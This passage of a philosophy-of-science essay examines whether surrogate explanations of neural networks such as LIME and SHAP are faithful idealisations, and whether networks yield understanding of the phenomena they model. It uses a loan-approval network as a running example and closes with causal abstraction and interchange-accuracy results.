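Critics argue that a surrogate cannot give us much understanding of the network, because it computes a different function and its outputs sometimes differ. Fleisher, who calls this the rationalisation objection, accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the same reasoning would imply that much successful science gives us little understanding. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they did not interact, though they do. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and bats reproduce asexually. These false assumptions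 are idealisations, made deliberately to aid understanding.

Fleisher uses several signs to distinguish an idealisation from a plain mistake. The falsehood should simplify the model, draw attention to factors that make no important difference (often by setting them to zero), and leave out real influences that would distract from the pattern of interest. LIME shows all these signs. It replaces a complicated function with a linear one, gives most inputs a coefficient of zero, and ignores drastic changes to a case. Ignoring drastic changes suits a loan applicant, who can more easily make small changes.

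This refutes the claim that surrogates are useless in principle, but it does not show that any particular surrogate is reliable. Fleisher admits that the signs are fallible and that different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered. He also replies to sceptics that scientists can study the evolution of bats or the climate only through models. That comparison works against him, because a bank can run its network on any applicant it invents, whereas a biologist cannot rerun evolution. Since the network is so easy to test, there is less excuse for relying on a surrogate that hasn't been checked against it.

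Páez doubts that surrogates fit the usual kinds of idealisation. In one kind, Galilean idealisation, scientists introduce distortions to make a calculation manageable and hope to remove them later. Páez observes that a surrogate with all its distortions removed would "become the very object it is meant to explain". Adding molecular interactions to the gas law, by contrast, yields a better equation that is still distinct from the gas. A surrogate is the same kind of thing as its target, so improving it leads back to explaining the network with itself, the empty explanation that the surrogate was supposed to avoid.

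Another tradition, named after Aristotle, strips a model down to the factors that make a difference. Páez thinks surrogates fail to do this because many of them can be equally accurate while using different inputs, and there is no known ground truth to choose between them. I think this shows only that matching a model's outputs is not enough to tell which inputs it uses, as COMPAS already illustrates. The model's owner can often find out by experiment.

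Some of Páez's examples are also not surrogates in the sense he needs. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, based only on their age and any previous failure to appear in court. On 165,000 cases, it did about as well as random forests with 64 inputs. But its developers trained it on court cases, not on a forest's outputs, so it models defendants rather than another model. It supports Rudin's advice better than it supports a theory of models of models.

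Páez proposes treating a surrogate as a tool, valued for what it lets people do with the network. In his view, it must approximate the network reasonably well, and developers must test whether users understand it. He cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one popular kind of explanation included a user study. The surrogate need not be true on this view, but users must be able to infer correctly what the network would do if the inputs were different, so much of the demand for faithfulness remains.

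### Telling idealisation from deception

In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The institute later removed this simplification because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts this case with the gas law. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone cannot make a model deceptive.

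Sullivan asks what purpose a surrogate serves, what justifies its way of idealising, what test would show that it meets its own standards, and how it reaches its users. A surrogate meant to isolate what matters should distort only what makes no difference. Physicists can show that the ideal gas law meets this standard by adding terms for the interactions between molecules and seeing that, at low pressure and high temperature, these terms contribute almost nothing.

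One possible test for a surrogate is whether g(x) = h(x) for every x. Sullivan reports a comparison in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. She notes that even perfect agreement would not show that the surrogate had picked out the right inputs. The test is also too strict, since a surrogate that passed it could replace the network.

Sullivan describes another test, called elimination, which removes the inputs that are irrelevant according to the explanation and checks that the network's decision stays the same. She knows of no experiment that has done this. The test comes closer to what an applicant wants to know, but anyone who uses it has to say which replacements count as removing an input, and why. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that only her declared income of 3 mattered. If an engineer replaces the 2 from her statements with 1, her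 score is 2 and the bank still refuses her, so the explanation passes. If the engineer replaces it with 3, her score is 0 and the bank accepts her, so the explanation fails.

Even a good idealisation can mislead people who don't recognise it. Physics students know that real molecules interact, but an applicant who sees a zero beside her job title has no reason to suspect that it is an approximation. Sullivan therefore wants user studies to check whether people understand an explanation's purpose and limits.

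She concludes that LIME and SHAP are at considerable risk of failing these standards. SHAP uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. As a remedy, she considers using several methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of the chemical bond. For example, an attack designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But this would require a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and several explanations at once may confuse the people who receive them.

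Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make agreement between methods a formal requirement. Before comparing methods, they test each one separately. A method should give similar explanations of similar cases. If z₁ and z₂ are two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and X(z) is the explanation of z, then

d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

where d′ and d measure distances between cases and between explanations, and ε and δ are tolerances that depend on the context. A method should also give different explanations of clearly different cases, with some exceptions. Certain heat maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, fail a version of this requirement for whole networks. They looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for networks with random weights, so they can hardly have shown what the networks had learned.

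Requiring similar explanations for similar cases is less safe. Two people might both have statements showing 2,000 euros a month, with one declaring 2,050 and the other 1,950. The bank's small network gives both a score of 0.05, and both are accepted. Yet declaring slightly more would raise the first person's score and lower the second's. Faithful local explanations of the two cases therefore have opposite signs, and a method could make them similar only by describing the network's behaviour less accurately. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can be wrong, and this example shows that inconsistent ones can be right, although erratic explanations are still a good reason to investigate.

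### Two steps from the world

Rudin points out that a surrogate gives the bank two models to check instead of one. The surrogate is a model of the network, which is itself a model of the borrowers, and errors in the two models can combine in unexpected ways.

Suppose the network makes the right yes-or-no decision for 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate agrees with it on 900. With only two possible answers, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. If all 100 disagreements fall on applicants the network judged correctly, the surrogate is right for 800 applicants. If they fall on the network's 100 mistakes, it is right for all 1,000. If the disagreements are unrelated to the mistakes, about 90 should fall on correct decisions and 10 on mistakes, which makes the surrogate right for about 900 − 90 + 10 = 820 applicants. So a surrogate that agrees 90% of the time with a network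 that is 90% accurate can itself be anywhere from 80% to 100% accurate.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that surrogates can contribute to scientific knowledge despite their distance from the network, provided that researchers state the limits of the approximation and test what it suggests against evidence. Oh compares surrogates to human experts' explanations of their own reasoning, which often fail to match what the experts attended to. But we trust such experts because their judgements have proved reliable, which is a reason to rely on their judgements and not on their explanations. The requirement to test against evidence supports Oh's argument better, since a surrogate can suggest a good hypothesis about borrowers even if it describes the network badly.

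Suppose the network is wrong about 100 of 1,000 people and a surrogate is right about all 1,000. The surrogate is a better model of borrowers than the network, but it misdescribes the network in those 100 cases. If the bank refused an applicant by mistake, the surrogate would have accepted her, so it cannot explain why the network refused her.

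## From the network to the world: philosophical arguments

Suppose the bank's engineers understand their network well enough to know which of an applicant's details it uses, how it combines them, and why it refused one person and accepted another. The bank also wants to know why people default, so that it can offer loans they can repay. In f ← h ← g, it has an excellent g and hopes to learn about f. Philosophers disagree about whether it can learn about f from g, and about whether it needs g at all, since it might learn about borrowers from a network that nobody understands.

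### Is opacity the obstacle?

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can learn about the world from an opaque network if they have evidence that connects it to the world. She calls a shortage of such evidence *link uncertainty*. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, which he ran with two sorts of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other sort, and after enough moves the board is segregated. So mild preferences could divide a city without any institutional racism. Many years passed before researchers found some limited evidence that such preferences do divide real cities. On Sullivan's view, the model could explain real segregation only once they had that evidence, although nobody had learned anything new about the model itself.

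She adds that many details of a model don't matter to its users. A computer can calculate 5! by keeping a running product (1, 2, 6, 24, 120), or by postponing every multiplication until it has broken the problem down to 1. A climate scientist whose model contains factorials doesn't need to know which method the computer uses. Sullivan calls such an unknown detail an implementation black box. She agrees that people who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would understand very little. But developers know how they trained a network, and they can find out roughly which parts of an input affect its output, which she thinks is enough.

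To show that the link is what counts, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One judges from photographs whether a mole is a melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Doctors already know a lot about how cancerous moles look, so this network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The link is weaker for Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. The network had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will develop the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to run tests.

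The last network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly distinguished a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and a gay woman from a straight woman 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

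The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that understanding why something happens does require understanding the network. One problem is that Sullivan's comparison keeps opacity constant and varies the link, so it can show that the link matters but not that opacity doesn't. A gardener who gives three plants the same small amount of water but different amounts of light may learn that light matters, but not whether more water would have helped.

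The analogy with factorials is also weak. A programmer who doesn't know how a computer calculates a factorial still knows what a factorial is, and the rule of Schelling's simulation can be stated in one sentence. Nobody has a comparable description of what Deep Patient computes. Opacity and link uncertainty also seem hard to separate in Sullivan's own cases. A strong reason to doubt the connection between the photographs and hormones was a fact about the network, that it relied on grooming. Someone who knew only the network's accuracy would have had less reason to object.

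Räz and Beisbart also point out that researchers don't fully understand why deep networks do so well on new cases, so a given network may be succeeding for the wrong reasons. They hope mathematical limits on a network's errors would make this less likely. Such limits would probably help less than Räz and Beisbart suggest, because they normally hold only if new cases come from the same source as the training cases, and a misleading feature can be present in both the training cases and the new ones.

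How far Sullivan's claim holds depends on what sort of understanding she means. She says that Deep Patient gives *how-possibly* explanations, which describe what could bring something about, and that *how-actually* explanations would need more evidence. But the network doesn't seem to give even a how-possibly explanation, because showing that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records doesn't describe a possible cause of it. The network can more plausibly provide a grasp of how things in some domain are connected, such as which diagnoses tend to precede which others. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, and it doesn't require an explanation.

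### What a scientist would have to know

Beisbart set out the requirements for explanation more fully in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). One of his examples is a group of 32 networks that predict the weather around the globe almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers used hardly any meteorology. Suppose that one of them correctly predicts a storm. For a scientist to understand on this basis why the storm happened, Beisbart requires that

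- the network contains an explanation of the storm, which must include something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and leave out irrelevant information;
- this explanation is correct, at least in its central respects;
- the scientist accepts it and has good reasons to do so;
- the scientist can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the air had been drier.

The first difficulty is finding any explanation in the network at all. We can write its prediction as an argument: the air now has certain temperatures and pressures, tomorrow's weather depends on these as the network's function specifies, and so there will be a storm. But the second premise contains no recognisable law or cause. A conventional simulation makes the same sort of prediction from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids in general, and its programmers know this because they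 put the equations in. The network might contain something equivalent, but scientists can't tell that from its successful predictions. Researchers recovered the law of gravitation from a network trained on planetary orbits, but they had already built Newton's second and third laws into it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

Beisbart considers two ways around the problem. The scientist might trust that the network contains the right explanation without knowing what it is. Or she might run the network on altered inputs whenever she wants to know what would have happened otherwise. He concludes that neither is enough, because in both cases she has no explanation of her own to reason with.

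This differs from Sullivan's diagnosis. Overwhelming evidence that the network gets the correlations in the weather right would leave little link uncertainty of that kind, but the scientist still wouldn't know whether anything in the network amounts to an explanation.

However, Beisbart agrees with Sullivan that people can learn about causes from a model without looking inside it. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model (a random forest, not a neural network) on the Earth's temperature and the factors that affect its energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human contribution, which suggests that human activity is a partial cause. The method works only if changing one input would leave the other causes unchanged, and researchers need to know a lot about the climate to be sure of this. This condition fails for the bank's network because people who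 never move also tend to have steadier jobs.

### Do networks represent anything?

These arguments assume that a network stands for the phenomenon it is used to model. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that an ambiguity in the word "representation" has confused this question. Computer scientists call the activity in a network's layers "representations" because it helps the network do its task. Philosophers of science call a model a representation if it stands for something in the world, which a layer can fail to do even when it is useful to the network.

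Duede accepts that a network as a whole represents the phenomenon it models, since its inputs and outputs stand for facts such as heights and weights. But he finds no good reason to think that the units and layers in between stand for parts of that phenomenon. Jha and colleagues, for example, trained a network to predict formation enthalpy, the heat a material absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements. The early layers seemed to group the elements as the periodic table does, and later layers seemed to reflect interactions between them, so the researchers concluded that the network had learned some chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to show. Later layers do combine numbers from earlier ones, but that doesn't necessarily mean they build complex concepts out of simple ones.

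He also argues that training spreads information so widely that adding a single example can change weights throughout the network, so any one unit's contribution seems too accidental to mean much. This argument is less convincing, because single units might change while a pattern across many of them stays the same. Braun and colleagues' result about linear networks also suggests that internal activity can be far from accidental, at least if the network is robust to random changes in its weights. In any case, Duede claims only that we lack good reasons to believe in detailed representation, and experiments might provide those reasons.

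In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan reaches a more optimistic conclusion by denying that a model has to resemble what it represents. She adopts Nguyen's view that a model represents something if people have a key for turning facts about the model into claims about its target. We can learn as much about Barack Obama from a photograph with inverted colours as from an ordinary one, if we know how to reverse the inversion. Similarly, the melanoma network can represent moles to someone with the right key, even though its developers resize the images to 299 by 299 pixels and turn them into lists of numbers.

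On this view, much depends on the key. Unlike an inverted photograph, which everybody knows how to read, the inside of a network has no ready-made key. With enough freedom to choose one, people could read almost anything into almost any network, which is why Li and colleagues insisted on a simple function when they defined a world model. Sullivan suggests a two-step key, in which a method of explanation identifies the features that the network relied on and scientists then connect those features to the disease. So people need g before they can read h as a detailed claim about f. Sullivan concedes that opacity may start to matter here, which brings her closer to Räz and Beisbart.

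Duede and Sullivan disagree less than one might expect. Both group neural networks with highly idealised models such as Schelling's checkerboard, and neither thinks that scientists can learn how the world works just by inspecting a network's weights.

### Internal models and bridge principles

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks instead whether a machine can itself understand part of the world. Freeborn deliberately uses a thin sense of "understand" that requires neither consciousness nor language. In this sense, a system understands a property of a phenomenon if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising examples, *bridge principles* connect the model to the phenomenon, and the system can use the model to work out the property.

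To see what bridge principles do, take Freeborn's example of a physics student who describes a sample of decaying barium with the equation

dN/dt = −λN

The same equation describes the charge on a discharging capacitor. The student's equation is about barium because she reads t as the time on the laboratory clock and N as the expected number of nuclei left, and sets λ from the measured half-life. The bank's bridge principles include the rules that turn facts about an applicant into a list of numbers and a score above 0.8 into a refusal. Freeborn therefore attributes understanding to the whole working system and not to the weights alone. The rules must be in place when the system is in use. Otherwise, a researcher could make any network seem to understand something by choosing a suitable interpretation afterwards.

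Freeborn also proposes a test to distinguish understanding from memorisation. Let ω be a situation, π a change to it that makes no difference to the property in question, and p̂ the system's prediction. Then a system that understands the property should satisfy

p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω))

For example, a network that recognises cats should still recognise them against a different background. But somebody has to decide which changes make no difference, and Freeborn grants that this depends on one's interests. If moving house has no effect on whether people repay, the bank's network fails the test. But the bank would have to know this before including a change of address in the test. So even a thin account of understanding presupposes some knowledge of the phenomenon from outside the network.

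Freeborn concludes that deep networks often do understand their subjects, but in a *fractured* way, through many locally reliable pieces that rarely correspond to the natural variables of the phenomenon. Even if this is right, it doesn't give the bank's staff any understanding of borrowers. Like Beisbart's scientist, they would have a network that may contain an explanation, but they couldn't say what it is.

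### A perfect explanation of a perfect network

Oh and Jin remove this last difficulty by supposing that the scientist has a fully faithful explanation of a fully reliable network. They argue that she would still not be entitled to say how the phenomenon works. What she wants to know is its structure, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

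1. Reliability depends only on how well the outputs of h match the outcomes of f.
2. Faithfulness depends only on how well g describes h.
3. Two networks can be equally reliable, and have equally faithful explanations, even though only one of them works as the phenomenon does.
4. Any rule that uses only reliability and faithfulness must treat these two networks alike.
5. So no such rule can justify the claim that the phenomenon works in the way g describes.

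One might question the second premise because researchers sometimes check explanations against expert judgement, for example by seeing whether a heat map highlights the tumour. Oh and Jin answer that this check assumes the network relies on the tumour. If the heat map highlights something else, the explanation may be wrong, or it may accurately describe a network that relies on the wrong part of the image.

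The argument depends most on its third premise, which Oh and Jin support with cases. The easiest to detect is a network that relies on a feature peculiar to its training data, because it does badly at other hospitals. This happened in a well-known study of chest X-rays. Their second case concerns a feature that misleads everywhere. Suppose that radiographers always position sick patients a little differently from healthy ones. One network recognises signs of disease and another recognises the position of the body. If 300 of 1,000 patients are sick, both networks pick out the same 300. The second network would fail at a hospital where radiographers had a different habit, and everyone would notice. But where the habit is the same, the two networks agree again, so testing them on another thousand patients doesn't tell them apart.

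A single sick patient in the position of a healthy one would settle the question, but by assumption no such patient ever appears. Researchers would have to create the case, either by editing an image to add the disease without changing the position, or by finding a ward that positions everyone identically. Both require knowledge about disease or hospitals that is not in the network.

In practice, position and disease would seldom coincide perfectly. Suppose they go together in only 95% of patients. The network that relies on position then gets the other 50 in every thousand wrong. But with 95% accuracy, it looks like a good network that makes some ordinary errors. Nobody can see what the 50 have in common unless someone thought to record how the patients were positioned.

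A faithful explanation could prompt them to do so, though this is easy to overlook because Oh and Jin emphasize the limits of such explanations. The two networks are equally reliable and their explanations are equally faithful, but one explanation mentions patches in the lungs and the other mentions the position of the body. Any doctor who reads the second will be suspicious, because body position doesn't cause lung infections. Knowledge about the phenomenon is still necessary, as Oh and Jin say, but very ordinary knowledge may be enough, and nobody would have known where to apply it without the explanation. This is a better reason to want to understand the network than the hope of reading the causes of disease directly from it.

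### The perfect tracker

In their third case, Oh and Jin remove the misleading feature and suppose that a network agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input, including those nobody will ever test. They argue that the network may still work quite differently from the phenomenon.

For example, somebody might put one marble into a jar on the first day, two on the second, three on the third, and so on. One program predicts the number of marbles after n days by adding 1 + 2 + … + n. Another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both give 55 for the tenth day, and they agree for every other day. A faithful explanation of the first program also describes how the jar fills up, but a faithful explanation of the second describes multiplying and halving, which don't correspond to anything done to the marbles.

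Suppose a scientist has the first program and concludes, correctly, that the jar fills up by daily additions. A colleague with the second program would have the same evidence for a false belief about the jar: a perfect record of prediction and a faithful explanation. Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist is right only by luck, so she doesn't know how the jar fills up.

The argument is sound about mechanisms, but it proves less about counterfactual organisation, which Oh and Jin also count as part of structure. Both programs correctly predict what would happen if the process ran for another day. More generally, if a model gives the right output whenever someone intervenes to change an input, we can learn from it what would happen under those interventions, whatever goes on inside it. On an account of causation like Woodward's, that is already causal knowledge. The bank's network doesn't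 provide this, because its response to changes of address reflects only a correlation. To establish that a model was right about interventions, the bank would have to intervene on borrowers or assume something about them, so Oh and Jin are still right to require outside evidence.

This problem affects every model in science, since any set of observations fits more than one theory. But builders of conventional models usually start from assumptions about how the phenomenon works, and they can defend those assumptions separately. Schelling deliberately gave his coins a preference that people might have, whereas nobody chose the workings of a trained network in this way.

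### Building the causes in

An obvious response is to choose some of them. Suppose the bank's engineers believe that changes of address are linked to default only through insecure work. They could design the network so that it must first estimate how insecure an applicant's job is and then predict default from this estimate. If the engineers are right, a faithful explanation of the network would then also describe a causal path in the world.

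Oh and Jin reply that the engineers built this path into the network rather than discovering it. If the engineers are wrong about insecure work, the network may still predict well, but a faithful explanation of it will describe a path that doesn't exist in the world. They add that the constraint only requires the network to go through an estimate of job insecurity. It may reach that estimate by a calculation that doesn't resemble anything in people's working lives. To rule this out, the engineers would have to specify every detail, which would leave nothing for the network to learn.

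The reply about the source of the structure seems right, and it matches Beisbart's remark about the planetary orbits. But the network can still add something. The engineers assumed only that insecure work leads to default. If they are right, and have allowed for other influences, they can learn from training how strong the effect is and whether it levels off, neither of which they knew beforehand.

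The point about finer details is also less damaging than it sounds. Sullivan's discussion of Schelling shows that an explanation can be correct at one level whatever the details at lower levels. If insecure work causes defaults, the bank has an explanation of defaults even if its network estimates insecurity in a peculiar way. The bank would be mistaken only if it presented that peculiar calculation as a further discovery about borrowers.

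So Oh and Jin show that the bank needs evidence from outside the network for its causal assumptions, not that such assumptions are useless. They say the same about more modest uses of an explanation. Even to propose insecure work as a hypothesis worth investigating, the bank needs some support from existing theory, similar cases that people already understand, or the prospect of a test.

### When the world explains the network

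Facts about the world can also help to explain why a network succeeds. Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) approaches this idea through the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr distinguished several levels for analysing a system that processes information: what it computes and why that is the right thing to compute, by what procedure it does so, and which physical parts carry out the procedure. Zednik applies these distinctions to machine learning, where asking why a network computes what it does leads one to look at its environment.

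Marr's example was a cash register. One could open it to find out how it adds up prices. But to see why it adds rather than multiplies, one has to look at the rules of shopping, which aren't written in the machine. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods are rung up shouldn't change the bill. Addition satisfies these rules, but multiplication doesn't, since a single free item would make the whole purchase free.

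Experimental evidence suggests that the same holds for the success of a trained network. As Freeborn recounts, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images with the correct labels and on images with random labels. The networks learned both sets perfectly. Those trained on the correct labels also did well on new images, whereas random labels contain no pattern that could carry over. The kind of network was the same in both cases, so the contrast must be due to the relation between the images and their labels, which for the correct labels is a regularity in the world that the network can learn.

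However, this is only part of the explanation. The networks had enough capacity to memorise the correct labels as well, and the existence of a regularity doesn't explain why they learned it instead. Many researchers suspect that the usual training methods tend to produce simple solutions. A full account of a network's success must therefore include facts about both the world and training, which is why Räz and Beisbart could use the same experiment to show how much about networks remains unexplained.

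If a regularity explains a network's success, one may be able to infer the regularity from the success. The weakest form of this inference is safe. If the bank's network predicts defaults well among new applicants, then something in the application forms is associated with default in that population. The bank may not have known this, and it can learn it without looking inside the network, as Sullivan would expect.

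Beisbart considers a stronger version of the argument. If scientists know that a network uses variables that belong to a real explanation, and its predictions keep coming true, it would be surprising if the explanation inside it were false. But he points out that a merely possible explanation might predict just as well. He also considers an argument from success alone, that a network could hardly succeed over an extremely broad range of cases without tracking real laws or causes. He has no objection in principle, but thinks that current networks have too narrow a range and could succeed by using correlations. His doubt is plausible for the networks he discusses, each trained for a single task. A general-purpose language model has a far broader range, which strengthens the inference, but its successes might still come from many separate shortcuts, as Freeborn's fractured picture would suggest.

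Arguing backwards from the shadow to the flagpole is attractive because a surveyor can use the shadow as evidence of the pole's height. But with the sun at 45 degrees, an upright ten-metre pole and a pole of just over seven metres that leans away from the sun at 45 degrees cast shadows of the same length. The surveyor cannot tell which pole is there by measuring the shadow more precisely.

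## Mathematical results: when an explanation says more than the network itself

A surveyor who could tilt the pole and watch its shadow could soon tell which of the two poles it was. Engineers can similarly intervene on a network by overwriting numbers inside it. Researchers on causality use such interventions to define exactly when a simple description is true of a complicated system, a relation called *causal abstraction*. Applied to f ← h ← g, it sets a condition for g to be right about how h works inside, not only about its outputs.

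### Intervening before or after simplifying

The definition goes back to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, adapted it for work on neural networks. Take a detailed model D and a coarse model C. Each consists of variables and rules for calculating them from one another. A map t turns states of D into states of C. An intervention i fixes some of D's variables at chosen values, and i* is the matching intervention on C. Then C is a causal abstraction of D if

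t(D[i]) = C[i*]

for every intervention i that we allow, where D[i] is the state that D reaches after i. We can intervene on the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify first and intervene on the coarse model, and we must get the same answer. Every intervention on C also has to match at least one on D. (Rubenstein and colleagues call this an exact transformation. Geiger and colleagues mostly keep the word "abstraction" for maps that assign a separate group of detailed variables to each coarse one.)

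Rubenstein and colleagues use total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease, to show what the condition rules out. Some trials found that raising it increased the risk, and others found the opposite. According to the medical consensus they cite, one type of cholesterol, LDL, raises the risk and another, HDL, lowers it. Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 120 and an HDL level of 50, for a total of 170. A diet that adds 20 to either one brings the total to 190, but the patient's risk rises if the increase is in LDL and falls if it is in HDL. A coarse model that uses only the total has to give one answer for 190, so it cannot match both outcomes.

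We can check the condition completely for a single unit of a network. Let a be 1 if a loan applicant has moved house in the past year and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if she has changed jobs. The unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU is the usual name for the function that turns negative numbers into zero:

| a | b | Inner sum a + b − 1 | Output | Are both on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | no |
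| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The obvious summary is that the unit detects whether both inputs are on. In the coarse model, a variable with the values yes and no replaces the inner sum, and the output is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The map t sends an inner sum of 1 to yes, sends 0 and −1 to no, and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose an applicant has both moved and changed jobs. If an engineer overwrites the inner sum of 1 with 0, the output drops to 0. The matching intervention on the coarse model changes yes to no, which also lowers its output to 0. Overwriting the sum with −1 has the same effect. The two models give the same output for all 12 combinations of four kinds of applicant and three values of the inner sum, so the summary is a causal abstraction of the unit.

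Every model is also a causal abstraction of itself. If t leaves each state as it is and each intervention matches itself, the condition becomes D[i] = D[i], which always holds. This is the bank's weight file again, perfectly accurate and no help to anyone. The relation also chains. If t simplifies D to C, and a further map u simplifies C to B, then

u(t(D[i])) = u(C[i*]) = B[i**]

so B is an abstraction of D. Representation doesn't chain like this, as Suárez's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge showed.

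The abstraction relation holds in only one direction when t merges states. "No" can mean an inner sum of 0 or of −1, and the coarse variable doesn't show which. Geiger and colleagues require a map to reach every state of the model it leads to, but the coarse model has only 16 combinations of values, while the unit's four variables have 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24. So no map can make the unit an abstraction of its own summary. If nothing merges, the relation is symmetric. The two equivalent versions of the bank's income network are abstractions of each other, since multiplying the first unit's activity by five turns one into the other and dividing by five turns it back. The asymmetry of ordinary modelling therefore also exists inside the network, between a detailed calculation and any summary that leaves something out.

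Whether a summary passes depends on which interventions we allow. An engineer might add 1 to the inner sum instead of fixing its value. This switches the unit on if the sum was 0, but not if it was −1, so no intervention in the coarse model matches it. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives a similar example, in which totals for groups of voters can replace individual votes only if nobody intervenes on a single vote.

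Leaving out detail can make an explanation better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird that pecks at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

But a plausible summary can also fail. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

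½ [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)]

For 5 and 3, this gives ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5. They summarise it as a model that checks whether the first number is at least as large as the second, then outputs the first if it is and the second if it isn't. They present this as an abstraction of the network, but it matches the network only if nobody alters the result of the check. If an engineer changes the first two units from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2, as though the second number were larger, the output is still ½(0 + 2 + 8) = 5, whereas the summary predicts 3. This is because the network adds half the numbers' difference to half their sum instead of selecting one of them.

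### Maps that fit any algorithm

Nobody can write down t by hand for a network with millions of weights, so researchers search for it by computer. They pick an algorithm that might describe the network and train an *alignment map* that assigns part of the network's activity to each variable of the algorithm. To test the map, they run the network on one input, replace the part assigned to one variable with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. With the unit above, they could start from an applicant with a = b = 1 and swap in the inner sum of an applicant with a = 0 and b = 1. The algorithm predicts an output of 0, and the unit does output 0. The share of correct predictions over many swaps is the interchange accuracy.

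Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect score means very little if the map can be as complicated as one likes. For any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map achieves it, provided that

- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
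- every layer has some pattern of activity that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The paper sums up its result by saying that any network maps to any algorithm, but it proves this only when the network and the algorithm already give the same answers. When they do, the test cannot distinguish one way of reaching those answers from another.

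The proof works because a map can act as an enormous lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activity in each layer, so the table can identify the input from the pattern and look up the value the algorithm's variable should have. When a researcher swaps in a new value, the table returns a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the predicted answer. Such a pattern always exists because, in every layer, some pattern of activity can produce each output. Li and colleagues required a simple function to guard against the same danger.

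The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. In one, language models from the Pythia family are given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and they must continue it with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person who appeared first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But when the map was itself a neural network, interchange accuracy was perfect for models of every size that still had their random starting weights. A random network cannot pick the right name, so the perfect accuracy must have come from the map.

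Sutter and colleagues also report less discouraging results. When the test used different names from those in the map's training, accuracy was low, so the map had not found a general rule. As the largest model learned, linear maps followed its real performance much more closely than non-linear maps did. With one algorithm for a smaller network, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map, although they suspect that a larger map would have succeeded. They conclude that researchers have to assume something about how networks store information, and that causal abstraction doesn't specify what to assume.

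Researchers usually assume that a network stores variables linearly, so they allow only linear maps. This helps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which even a linear map links causally unrelated parts of a network's activity into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, a map makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Finding such an imitation doesn't prove that the network lacks the real variable, because the network may store it in a non-linear form that the map cannot reach.

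Icard and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They are inclined to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map fits, because an engineer can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are the same, whether two facial expressions are the same, and whether these two answers agree. If the child has learned a general rule, it should also work for arrows that point up or down. A good explanation predicts what happens in new cases like this, which a lookup table for shapes and faces does not do.

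This reply is sensible, and the failure with new names supports it. But it means the choice of explanation no longer depends on the network alone. Somebody has to decide which new cases matter, and Icard and colleagues agree that this depends on why people want an explanation.

### 45,702 explanations of one network

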